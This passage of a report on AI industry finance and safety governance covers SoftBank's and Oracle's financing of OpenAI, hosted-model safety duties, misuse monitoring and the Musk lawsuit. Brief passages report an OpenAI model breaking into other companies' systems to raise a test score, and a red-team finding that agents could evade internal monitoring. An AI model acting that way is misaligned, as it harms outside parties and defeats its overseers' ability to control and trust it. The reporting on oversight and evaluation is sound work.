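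The same difference helps explain what happened to the promises of 2014. OpenAI remained a separate company, so Microsoft had to give something up each time it wanted to weaken the AGI clause. DeepMind's founders sold their company first and negotiated for independence afterwards. Even if the terms of the sale were legally binding, the founders would have had to challenge their own employer to enforce them.

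Researchers' freedom to leave may be the strongest check on Google's power over the laboratory. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August with three other senior researchers to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation. Dean told the *New York Times* that the new company might make decisions "not necessarily in the company's purist financial interests". Google will invest in Discovery Loop and supply its cloud computing, as it does for Anthropic, but it no longer has authority over these researchers, who were among its best known.

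Alphabet's shareholders bear the whole loss if DeepMind's research fails, but they can afford large losses. Google's advertising, subscription and device businesses made an operating profit of $40.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026, more than the $35.7 billion Alphabet spent on buildings and equipment. DeepMind can therefore keep working through a bad year without raising money from new investors, which an independent developer might have to do. Google can also move chips from Gemini to Search or to paying customers if a research project disappoints.

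That cushion has thinned. Alphabet's free cash flow was minus $5.9 billion in the second quarter, the first negative figure since 2004. In the third quarter, growth in clicks on Google's ads slowed to 8%, and Alphabet's commitments reached $1.08 trillion (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Alphabet's shares fell after its revenue and profit both missed expectations (Wheatley, 2026, *Alphabet's stock sinks after shocking investors with top-and-bottom line miss*).

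Google shares the risk of its Anthropic investment with other investors, who would absorb part of any loss. For now, the investment also protects Google against DeepMind falling behind. When a customer switches from Gemini to Claude, Google loses a sale but recovers some of the money through the computing power it rents to Anthropic and its stake in the company.

Outsiders know much less about dealings within Google than about dealings between separate companies. Alphabet reports results for Google Services, Google Cloud and a group of smaller ventures, but not for DeepMind. Pichai has not disclosed how much computing DeepMind receives or how many customers go without because of it. By contrast, a lawsuit made Microsoft's 2019 agreement with OpenAI public, and Anthropic had to describe its contracts in a prospectus before it could sell shares to the public. That prospectus gave one of the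 few public figures for how much of Google's computing any single user has a claim to.

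## SoftBank, Nvidia and Oracle as financiers of OpenAI

OpenAI depends on outside backers to cover years of losses, whereas DeepMind has a parent company with advertising profits. Three of OpenAI's largest backers make little or no money from frontier models of their own. SoftBank buys OpenAI's shares and builds data centres for it. Nvidia sells the chips OpenAI uses and has also bought shares. Oracle borrows to build data centres and rents them to OpenAI, so it finances OpenAI's growth without being a shareholder.

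### Masayoshi Son's artificial superintelligence

Masayoshi Son, SoftBank's founder and chief executive, wants to go well beyond AGI. In *Realizing Artificial Super Intelligence (ASI) for the Evolution of Humanity*, Son (2024) defined ASI as AI ten thousand times more intelligent than people and expected it around 2034. He thought AGI would arrive in less than ten years but would only match a human genius and would not change society dramatically. He expected ASI to emerge when many AGI systems stimulated each other to improve faster and faster.

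Nobody could check the figure of ten thousand, because intelligence has no unit that would make such a ratio meaningful. In *Leading ASI's Four Key Areas to Become the No. 1 Platform Provider*, Son (2026) omitted the number and wrote instead that ASI would "far surpass human intelligence" and had to be "guided by wisdom". He also made his timeline less specific, and now hopes to bring about ASI in his seventies, which run from August 2027 to August 2037.

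In SoftBank Group's *Message from Our CEO* (2025), Son said he wanted SoftBank to be the world's leading "ASI platform provider" within ten years. He predicted that by then a few ASI companies would generate value equal to at least 5% of the world's GDP, or about $9 trillion, perhaps with profit margins close to 50%. SoftBank would need a strong position in AI models, chips, data centres and robots. OpenAI is its main partner for models, and Arm, which SoftBank controls, designs chips.

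Anyone who believes that forecast will think tens of billions of dollars is a cheap price for a stake in OpenAI. Son told shareholders in June 2026 that calling AI a bubble was "an insult to AI" (Seo, 2026, *Son Masayoshi says there is no time to retire*). Investors were less convinced. SoftBank's holdings were worth ¥74 trillion that month after subtracting debt, but its market value was only half that. Doubts about AI probably explain only part of the gap, because holding companies often trade at a discount.

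### How SoftBank paid for its stake

SoftBank Group's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) called AGI a "key milestone on the path to ASI" and OpenAI the partner closest to reaching it. But the condition SoftBank attached to the investment concerned OpenAI's legal structure, not its technology.

SoftBank's agreement with OpenAI, signed on March 31, 2025, valued OpenAI at $260 billion before the new money. It provided up to $40 billion in two instalments, and SoftBank planned to have co-investors supply $10 billion of that. The first instalment was $10 billion. The second would be up to $30 billion if OpenAI's for-profit arm changed how it divided profits among investors by the end of 2025 (or, in some circumstances, early 2026), and only $10 billion if it didn't. OpenAI could therefore lose up to $20 billion if it failed to restructure, which it needed Microsoft's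 consent to do. This strengthened Microsoft's position when it renegotiated the AGI clause with OpenAI in October 2025.

OpenAI restructured in time, and SoftBank paid its remaining $22.5 billion on December 26. Co-investors put in $11 billion, bringing the total to $41 billion, according to SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025).

SoftBank had to sell assets and borrow heavily to finance OpenAI. It sold its entire stake in Nvidia for $5.83 billion in October 2025 and planned to invest some of the proceeds in OpenAI, according to Jiji Press' *SoftBank Group Posts Record 2.9-T.-Yen Profit* (2025). The capital markets publication IFR reported that SoftBank secured another $9.1 billion of loans against its shares in Arm and its Japanese mobile business in the last quarter of the year. It sold $6.1 billion of bonds and drew $6.5 billion from a bridge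 loan, a short-term loan that a company expects to replace with longer-term finance.

In February 2026, SoftBank promised OpenAI another $30 billion in the same funding round as Amazon's $50 billion. OpenAI's valuation had risen to $730 billion before the new money. SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) scheduled three tranches of $10 billion for April 1, July 1 and October 1. 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026) reports that SoftBank paid all three on schedule, bringing its total investment to $64.6 billion for about 13% of OpenAI.

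SoftBank borrowed for these tranches too. It arranged a $40 billion bridge facility in March and drew $30 billion of it. In September it decided to repay the $25.9 billion it still owed, according to SoftBank Group's *Early Repayment of Bridge Loans* (2026). The same month, it secured an $11.87 billion two-year loan from about 20 banks, according to Business Standard's *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026). It also announced ¥1.76 trillion (about $11 billion) of foreign-currency bonds, its largest simultaneous bond offering, according to News On Japan's *SoftBank Expands AI Investments With 1.76 Trillion Yen Bond Issue*. The bonds paid for the last tranche. SoftBank now has more time to repay its debts, but it will owe the money regardless of what happens to OpenAI.

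SoftBank raised $10 billion through what it calls a "loan using OpenAI shares". Singh (2026) explains in *OpenAI Is SoftBank’s Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?* that a significant fall in the shares' value can force the borrower to put up more cash or repay the loan, although the shares are not collateral. At the end of September, SoftBank valued its OpenAI shares at $99.6 billion, $45 billion more than it had paid for them. Their value would have to fall by about 45% to wipe out that gain, but a smaller fall could force the borrower to put up cash or repay the loan.

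SoftBank's policy is to keep its net debt below 25% of the value of its holdings in normal times, and below 35% even in an emergency. The ratio can rise without new borrowing if the holdings lose value. If net debt were 20% of holdings and the holdings lost 30% of their value, the ratio would rise to about 29%. SoftBank would then have to sell assets at low prices or stay above its normal limit.

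### Three promises from headline to payment

A large AI deal usually starts with an announcement, and the announced sum is often a maximum or a forecast. Part of it may then become a contract with dates and conditions, and the money is paid only once the companies meet those conditions. SoftBank paid each of its two commitments in full less than a year after announcing it, but three larger promises to OpenAI have progressed much less evenly.

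| Promise | Announced or reported | Contracted | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate | $500 billion over four years | Separate agreements for individual sites | One Texas campus nearly complete, another about to receive chips |
| Nvidia's investment | Up to $100 billion | $30 billion in the February 2026 funding round | Nvidia no longer expects to invest the full $100 billion |
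| Oracle's cloud contract | About $300 billion over five years | Signed, but the terms are not public | Oracle says it has the money to build; most of the revenue is still to come |

OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX announced Stargate at the White House on January 21, 2025. They said they would spend $500 billion over four years on data centres for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion immediately. OpenAI later equated the full sum with 10 gigawatts of capacity. SoftBank Group (2025) told shareholders that outside investors would help finance each project, so SoftBank's own contribution would be "limited relative to the total project scale".

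Stargate's progress is easier to follow by site than in dollars. *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (Dina, 2026) quotes an Oracle statement from November 20 about two campuses in Texas. Abilene, where OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, was nearly complete. Shackelford, a roughly one-gigawatt site, had all its permits, and Oracle expected to hand over Nvidia's newest systems there within weeks. This was real progress, but the four-year plan was almost half over by then.

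Singh reports that SoftBank's affiliate SB Energy is expected to build and own an 8-gigawatt complex in Ohio and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. The complex would have four-fifths of the capacity OpenAI associated with all of Stargate. SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, would also become its landlord. A long lease helps a developer borrow for construction, but the lenders have to believe that OpenAI will still be paying rent in the 2040s.

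**Nvidia.** In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent under which OpenAI would install at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems and Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in stages as each gigawatt came into use. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had told investors a month earlier that a gigawatt of AI data centre cost $50 billion to $60 billion, of which Nvidia's products accounted for about $35 billion. Nvidia would therefore have invested roughly $10 billion for every $35 billion of its products that OpenAI used, so critics of circular finance often cited the plan as an example.

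A letter of intent generally doesn't oblige either side to complete a deal, and Nvidia warned in its November 2025 quarterly report that it might never sign a final agreement. In February 2026 it agreed to invest $30 billion in the same round as Amazon and SoftBank. The next month, Huang said that investing the full $100 billion was probably "not in the cards" because OpenAI planned to go public. OpenAI arguably lost less than the remaining $70 billion, since it would have received the full sum only if it installed all ten gigawatts. Nvidia was still interested in financing its customers and had promised Anthropic $10 billion.

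The *Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years. *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Moves To Silence Funding Doubts* (Scott, 2026) gave the same figure 14 months later. Spread evenly, that would be about $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $50 billion in November 2026.

After raising $20 billion from debt and new shares in November, Oracle said it had all the funding it needed to fulfil the contract, and that any media reports to the contrary would be "incorrect and wrong". Part of that funding is vendor financing, in which suppliers let a customer pay later. Oracle does not expect positive free cash flow until the second half of fiscal 2028, which begins in December 2027.

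Oracle was talking about its own ability to build. Its shareholders and lenders carry the separate risk that OpenAI can't pay, though most of that risk is some way off. In the investment blog post *Oracle booked $664 billion in future business*, Mark (2026) reports that Oracle expected to turn only 13% of its signed business into revenue over the following year, or about $86 billion from all its customers.

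### Testing $665 billion against revenue

In March 2026, OpenAI gave investors a document that reportedly listed about $665 billion of spending on compute through 2030 and named Microsoft as a risk. At the time, Microsoft still had the exclusive right to host much of what OpenAI sold. The two companies amended their agreement a month later.

The sum is roughly consistent with OpenAI's known contracts. Its commitments to Oracle ($300 billion), Microsoft ($250 billion) and Amazon ($138 billion) add up to $688 billion, although some of that spending will fall after 2030. The sum is much less than the $1.4 trillion over eight years that Sam Altman mentioned in November 2025, partly because it covers a shorter period.

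The projections PitchBook used imply that OpenAI expected to take in between $540 billion and $675 billion by 2030. Its compute spending would equal 99 cents per dollar of revenue at the top of that range and $1.23 at the bottom. Anthropic spent 58 cents per dollar of revenue on compute in the third quarter of 2026. To match that ratio with the same compute spending, OpenAI would need about $1.15 trillion of revenue.

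OpenAI's first-quarter revenue and autumn sales suggest that it will take in around $35 billion in 2026. Its revenue would then have to grow by about 70% a year for four years to total $665 billion from 2026 through 2030. That would cover only its compute, leaving nothing for salaries or Microsoft's revenue share.

OpenAI's revenue reportedly stopped growing in late 2026. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, relays a report that annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below what the company had expected. Revenue had grown 50% between the second and third quarters, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*.

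Two months is a short time, and annualised revenue is an imprecise measure. Companies calculate it by projecting recent sales over a full year, and OpenAI declined to tell Forlini exactly how it does this. Mark reported in October that investors had been circulating a figure of $70 billion before the lower number emerged, and attributed the gap to accounting. OpenAI said that its advertising business was growing quickly and that annualised revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter.

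OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion in 2026, and a source familiar with its finances told Forlini that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough to last almost three years at that rate. But the rate will probably rise as Oracle and others finish more data centres and start charging for them.

OpenAI may end up paying less than the $665 billion that makes its commitments look unaffordable in these tests, or paying it later. It will owe much of the money only as its suppliers deliver capacity, so construction delays would also delay payments. OpenAI and its suppliers can also change their contracts, as OpenAI and Microsoft did several times in seven years. A supplier that pushed OpenAI into bankruptcy would lose its largest customer, so it would have a strong reason to accept smaller or later payments.

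Suppliers can also point out that demand for computing exceeds supply. Both Google and Anthropic ran short of capacity in 2026. If OpenAI couldn't pay for a data centre full of Nvidia chips, Oracle could rent it to someone else.

How much that protects Oracle depends on why OpenAI runs short. If customers move to Anthropic and Google, those companies will need more computing and may want Oracle's. If demand for AI weakens everywhere, many developers will have spare capacity at once, and Oracle will have to rent out its data centres for much less than it planned. The evidence from late 2026 mostly fits the first explanation. Forlini attributes OpenAI's slowdown partly to the poor reception of GPT-6.2 and describes strong competition from Anthropic for business customers. Google's latest model was also gaining market share.

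The shortage helps OpenAI itself less. It could avoid paying for capacity it didn't need only if its contracts let it cancel or pass the capacity on, and the terms of its largest contract are secret. Based on the published figures, OpenAI will probably have to renegotiate or delay some of its commitments unless its growth recovers soon.

### What the fall in AI shares changed

SoftBank's shares fell as much as 13% on September 14, 2026, when calls for a slowdown in AI development hit technology stocks (Stanciuc, 2026, *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI*). But SoftBank had just borrowed more than the $10 billion it originally sought. It still sold its bonds later that month, and Oracle raised its $20 billion in November. Companies with other assets and businesses could evidently still raise money for OpenAI's expansion.

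OpenAI had more trouble raising money in its own name. By early December it was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering both the amount and the valuation it sought. Landymore reported that its operating loss in the previous quarter was $13.5 billion. Anthropic's shares were trading 45% above their offering price, so investors had not turned against AI developers in general.

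Bad news about OpenAI can also quickly affect its suppliers' share prices. On December 4, after the report about OpenAI's flat revenue, Nvidia's shares fell 8% and those of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, fell 12%. Forlini noted that Huang's appearance before a Senate committee the day before had also hurt Nvidia, so the OpenAI report was only part of the cause.

OpenAI plans to go public in 2027, which could bring in far more than the $20 billion it was struggling to raise privately. The listing would also convert SoftBank's preferred shares into common stock with a market price that changes daily. SoftBank now revalues its stake once a quarter, but its lenders would then be able to see at any time whether OpenAI's shares had fallen far enough to cause SoftBank problems.

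## Who is responsible for safety when a partner hosts the model

When a bank uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock, Anthropic has trained the model, Amazon runs it, and the bank's employees decide what to ask it. If someone stole the bank's password and used Claude to plan a cyberattack, any of the three companies might be able to notice. The published safety policies of developers and hosts mostly deal with whether a new model is safe enough to release. They leave much of what happens after release to contracts, most of which are secret.

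### What the safety frameworks cover

Twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by the end of 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve use a similar basic method. A company lists dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and tests its models for them. If a model crosses a threshold, the company has to add safeguards. The table compares five of these policies.

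| Company and version | What triggers action | Who decides | Models covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 (revision promised in August 2026) | "High" or "critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cyberattack or AI self-improvement | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Its own |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Ability to help make chemical or biological weapons, commit sabotage or automate research | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Its own; the officer also reviews major deployment partnerships |
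| Microsoft, February 2026 | "High" or "critical" ability in weapons, cyberattack or autonomy | Executive officers or their delegates | Its own, and others' models that it has heavily fine-tuned |
| Amazon, 2025 | "Critical" ability in weapons, cyberattack or automated AI research | Senior executives | Its own |
| Google, 2025 | "Critical capability levels" for misuse, AI research and loss of control | Internal governance bodies | Its own |

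Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) gives the clearest rule for other developers' models, mentioning them only where Microsoft fine-tunes one using more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If Microsoft doesn't know the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations. That is about half the computation used to pre-train Microsoft's own MAI-Thinking-1, on the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token. Adapting Claude to a customer's paperwork would fall far below the threshold, and offering Claude on Azure without fine-tuning it doesn't count.

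Hosted models still fall under Microsoft's wider AI governance program, which applies to everything it deploys. The company has reorganised the program's internal standard around models, platform services and applications, according to a Microsoft report described in *Microsoft tightens AI governance as agentic risks rise* (Lagonsin, 2026). A hosted Claude presumably belongs under platform services. But Microsoft's promise to pause if it can't reduce a risk enough is in its frontier framework, which mostly excludes hosted models.

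Amazon's position is similar. Its submission to the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a voluntary international scheme, describes Amazon as both a developer and a deployer of AI but covers only its Nova models. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* likewise sets thresholds for the models Amazon develops. Amazon published the results of applying this framework to Nova Premier in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* and has since begun winding down the model.

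This division makes sense because only the developer can test a model during training and change how it behaves, and three clouds repeating the same tests on Claude would add little. It makes less sense for jobs the host is better placed to do, such as guarding the machines. Microsoft points out that it runs the infrastructure its own models use, so it can protect the data centre, the model and the product together. Anthropic rents nearly all of its computers, so it can't do that alone.

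Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes precautions against the theft of model weights. In May 2025, however, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats that its main security standard is supposed to stop. It reasoned that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that few employees would be able to steal one. That reasoning may be right about weapons, but the change seems to leave protection against a skilled thief on a cloud company's staff largely to the cloud company.

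The frameworks are least detailed on loss of control, where a model escapes effective human direction. Microsoft added this to its list of tracked risks in February 2026 but set no threshold, writing that it was still researching how to test for it. By then, its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, had promised to put human control ahead of capability. Staff who wanted to hold back a Microsoft model over loss of control would have had no agreed level of risk to cite.

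### Who watches for misuse of Claude

Between June and September 2026, Anthropic and Amazon changed their minds about who should look for people misusing the model after its release.

Until June, Amazon kept Bedrock customers' prompts and the models' answers within AWS, and the models' developers never saw them, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic ended this with Claude Fable 5. To use it, customers had to let Amazon send their prompts and the model's answers to Anthropic, which kept them for 30 days and could have its staff read them.

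Anthropic's reason was that serious misuse can span many requests. Someone preparing a cyberattack might ask a series of harmless-looking questions from different accounts, and a filter that checks each request and then deletes it would miss the pattern. Anthropic therefore made Fable 5 a "Covered Model", its term for models with extra rules on data and access. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, these rules "follow the model" onto Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds.

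Banks and hospitals often can't give such data to a new company without breaking their own rules. Mowshowitz lists the retention policy among the problems that hurt Anthropic in the third quarter, when its growth slowed, along with several less popular models and strong competition from OpenAI. How much the policy contributed is unknown.

Fable 5.1 followed on September 1 with different terms. On Bedrock, Amazon's staff could now review the stored data for safety, IT Brief Australia reported. Anthropic also announced a third arrangement, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The customer stores the data in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of this data for signs of misuse and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate. Anthropic planned to introduce this in phases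 during the autumn and to let eligible customers go without data retention until it was ready. The Stack reported that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August.

The job of investigating suspicious use went from Amazon to Anthropic, back to Amazon, and then, for eligible customers, to the customer. The last arrangement should work well against stolen passwords, because the customer is the victim and wants to know. It works less well if the customer's own managers are behind the misuse, since the warning goes to them. Connecting activity across several companies, which was one of the original reasons for keeping the data, may also be harder when each company holds its own records. Anthropic has kept some protection in every case, because its filters still check all requests as they arrive and it can withdraw the option to go without data retention.

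Developers can also bind a host's customers by contract. Microsoft requires customers who use xAI's Grok on its cloud to accept xAI's usage policy, and gives xAI the right to enforce it. This lets xAI act against an abuser it has no direct contract with, if it learns of the abuse.

### The test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI once had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to settle such questions. It reviewed new models for serious risks before release. In late 2022, Microsoft bypassed the board when it tested a version of Bing in India that used an early form of GPT-4.

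Roose (2024) reported this in the *New York Times* article *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance*. His source, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had been told that Microsoft had not waited for the board's approval. Kokotajlo also said that the board learned of the test from reports of Bing behaving strangely toward users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

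Microsoft at first denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, it acknowledged that Bing had run small tests that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. It also conceded that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand, though it said approval came later.

OpenAI made no comparable public admission at the time, and most of what is known about its side comes from people who were on its board. Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, found in a biography of Sam Altman (2025) that the independent directors learned of the skipped review from an employee who stopped one of them in a hallway just after a six-hour meeting. Neither Altman nor Greg Brockman had mentioned it at the meeting.

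The tests were small, and nobody has shown that they hurt anyone. But the review depended on Microsoft choosing to ask for it. Microsoft already had the model, the computers and the users, so the safety board could object only if someone told it about the tests. Microsoft still has a licence to OpenAI's models through 2032. A board shared with Microsoft also couldn't oversee the models OpenAI now sells through Amazon unless Amazon joined.

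### Promises that would cost partners money

A partner loses little when a developer runs more tests, but it could lose a great deal if the developer withheld a model or stopped competing. OpenAI and Anthropic have both made promises that might lead them to do one of these things.

OpenAI's Charter promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and help it instead, typically once the rival has "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" at building AGI. That seemed remote in 2018. In October 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind put AGI two to three years away, so a rival's leader now believes his company is close to meeting the condition. OpenAI would still have to agree with his forecast and accept that Google shared its values.

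Keeping the promise would be ruinous for some of OpenAI's backers. SoftBank has no stake in Anthropic or Google that would offset the loss on its OpenAI shares. Amazon and Microsoft own parts of both OpenAI and Anthropic, so they would lose less if OpenAI stepped aside for Anthropic.

The promise probably no longer has any practical force. It was a statement of principle that no one was appointed to enforce, and Altman left it out of the principles he published in April 2026. OpenAI has since taken on hundreds of billions of dollars in computing contracts that it can pay for only by continuing to compete.

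OpenAI has a firmer obligation under the agreements it reached in October 2025 with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who allowed it to restructure. A safety and security committee of its nonprofit parent, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can require safeguards and halt a model's release, even if OpenAI's own thresholds would allow the release. On safety matters, the directors of the for-profit company may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the interests of shareholders such as Microsoft and SoftBank.

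OpenAI can't drop this commitment as easily as it dropped the Charter's promise, because it made the commitment to officials who can take it to court. But it is unclear whether halting a release would bind Microsoft, which has its own licence to the models, and a halt would not reduce what OpenAI owes for computing.

**Slowing down.** OpenAI's most expensive safety decision in 2026 was about training. In July, one of its models broke into the systems of Modal Labs and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to raise its score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". OpenAI then found early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of cyberattack capability.

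OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also isolated its research computers more strictly and expanded its monitoring, which now uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

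OpenAI did this without waiting for its competitors and reported "great cost and delays". But its account does not mention the committee that can halt releases. The pause was also short, as OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, about three weeks after describing these measures.

Anthropic has been more open about not wanting to slow down alone. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's original safety policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic replaced that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose the ability to do useful safety research.

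The current policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, which roughly means one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or that doubles the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It may resume if it loses its lead.
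- If all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

In the third and most likely situation, several developers are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case, only to "strongly consider" pausing. Pausing then would lose it the most customers, and would arguably do the least good if no other developer joined in.

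Mowshowitz reads the S-1 the same way, though he notes that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators without waiting for its competitors. Anthropic's research institute went slightly further in an essay, writing that it expects Anthropic would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Lawfare quotes the essay and discusses whether competitors could lawfully agree to do this.

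More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow AI development if needed. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and both companies endorsed it, according to Fortune (2026). A slowdown would affect Amazon and Microsoft mostly through the value of their shares, because Anthropic would still owe them its minimum payments, though it would have a harder time making them.

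### What outsiders can check

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades developers in its *AI Safety Index*. For the December 2025 edition, it collected public documents and companies' survey answers, and sorted the evidence into 35 indicators in six areas. A panel of eight experts then graded the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, and Google DeepMind got a C. None of the eight companies got above a D in the area the institute calls existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that is at least as capable as people.

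These grades are a rough guide. The institute has a strong view about the dangers, and the panel could judge only what companies had disclosed. The edition also came out before Anthropic rewrote its policy and before OpenAI's pause. The bigger gap for hosted models is that the panel graded neither Amazon nor Microsoft, so the grades can't help a business choosing between Bedrock and Azure decide which host is safer.

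Outside evaluators gained much closer access to AI labs in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff and compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic said it cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026).

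The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's power. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, and their regulator can order changes, while METR can only publish. Even so, close access has already revealed things that a grading panel would have missed. A researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal AI agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that they found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. The second finding is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's August account, in which the company wrote that its earlier monitoring had focused on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning runs, though it conceded that it had not monitored every training run that used tools.

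All of these evaluators work inside the developers. They can examine how Anthropic trains and tests Claude, but the agreements don't give them a similar role at Amazon, Google or Microsoft, where many customers use it.

### How the law divides the duties

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is small relative to these companies' revenue.

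Under the European Union's AI Act, the duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops a general-purpose model and puts it on the market under its own name. The EU's code of practice explains how providers can comply, and its safety chapter covers the most powerful models, which the law presumes to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Microsoft evidently took its rule for fine-tuned models from this one, since it revised its framework after the EU finished the code, aligning the framework's scope with the new laws.

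Neither law gives a company these duties just for hosting a model. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have them for the large models they train themselves, but Anthropic remains responsible for Claude on all three clouds. A host that builds a product on another company's model, as Microsoft does with Copilot, can have separate duties in Europe for that product.

The laws also rely heavily on rules that companies write for themselves. GovAI notes that voluntary policies like Anthropic's served as a foundation for both laws. Under SB 53, a developer must follow its own framework, but it chooses the thresholds and can change them if it publishes its reasons. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet the legal requirements, while its older Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond them (OpenAI, 2026). Having two documents makes it easier to see what the law requires,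 but it also lets OpenAI relax its voluntary practices without changing the document it wrote for regulators.

Both companies could still deny responsibility if the India test were repeated. SB 53 requires a developer to publish its report when it releases a new frontier model. If Microsoft again gave users an unreleased OpenAI model without asking, OpenAI could argue that it had not released the model, and Microsoft could argue that it had not trained it.

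## What courts and competition authorities found

Outsiders learned of the test in India from a former employee. They know many other private details of these partnerships because courts and competition authorities made the companies hand over contracts, emails and strategy papers.

### Musk's suit and the verdict

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015, gave it $38 million in its early years and left its board in 2018. He later founded xAI. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, arguing that they had turned a charity into a business for their own benefit. He also named Microsoft as a defendant, accusing it of helping them.

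The trial took place in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes two claims, unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust, which means using a charity's assets against the purpose for which donors gave them. Musk wanted the defendants to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit. He also asked the court to unwind the for-profit company and remove Altman and Brockman from their jobs.

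On May 18, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took about two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports.

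The jury therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the jurors also did not rule on whether Microsoft had aided and abetted a breach, or on OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself behaved improperly by trying to hire away its staff.

Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. According to Fortune, the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult because the jury had decided a question of fact, and she said so much evidence supported its finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot".

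The verdict removed a threat to OpenAI's plans to go public, but it doesn't show how the partnership with Microsoft worked. The exhibits are more useful for that. Microsoft's executives wrote most of them years before Musk sued, when they had little reason to think a jury would read them.

### Why Microsoft invested

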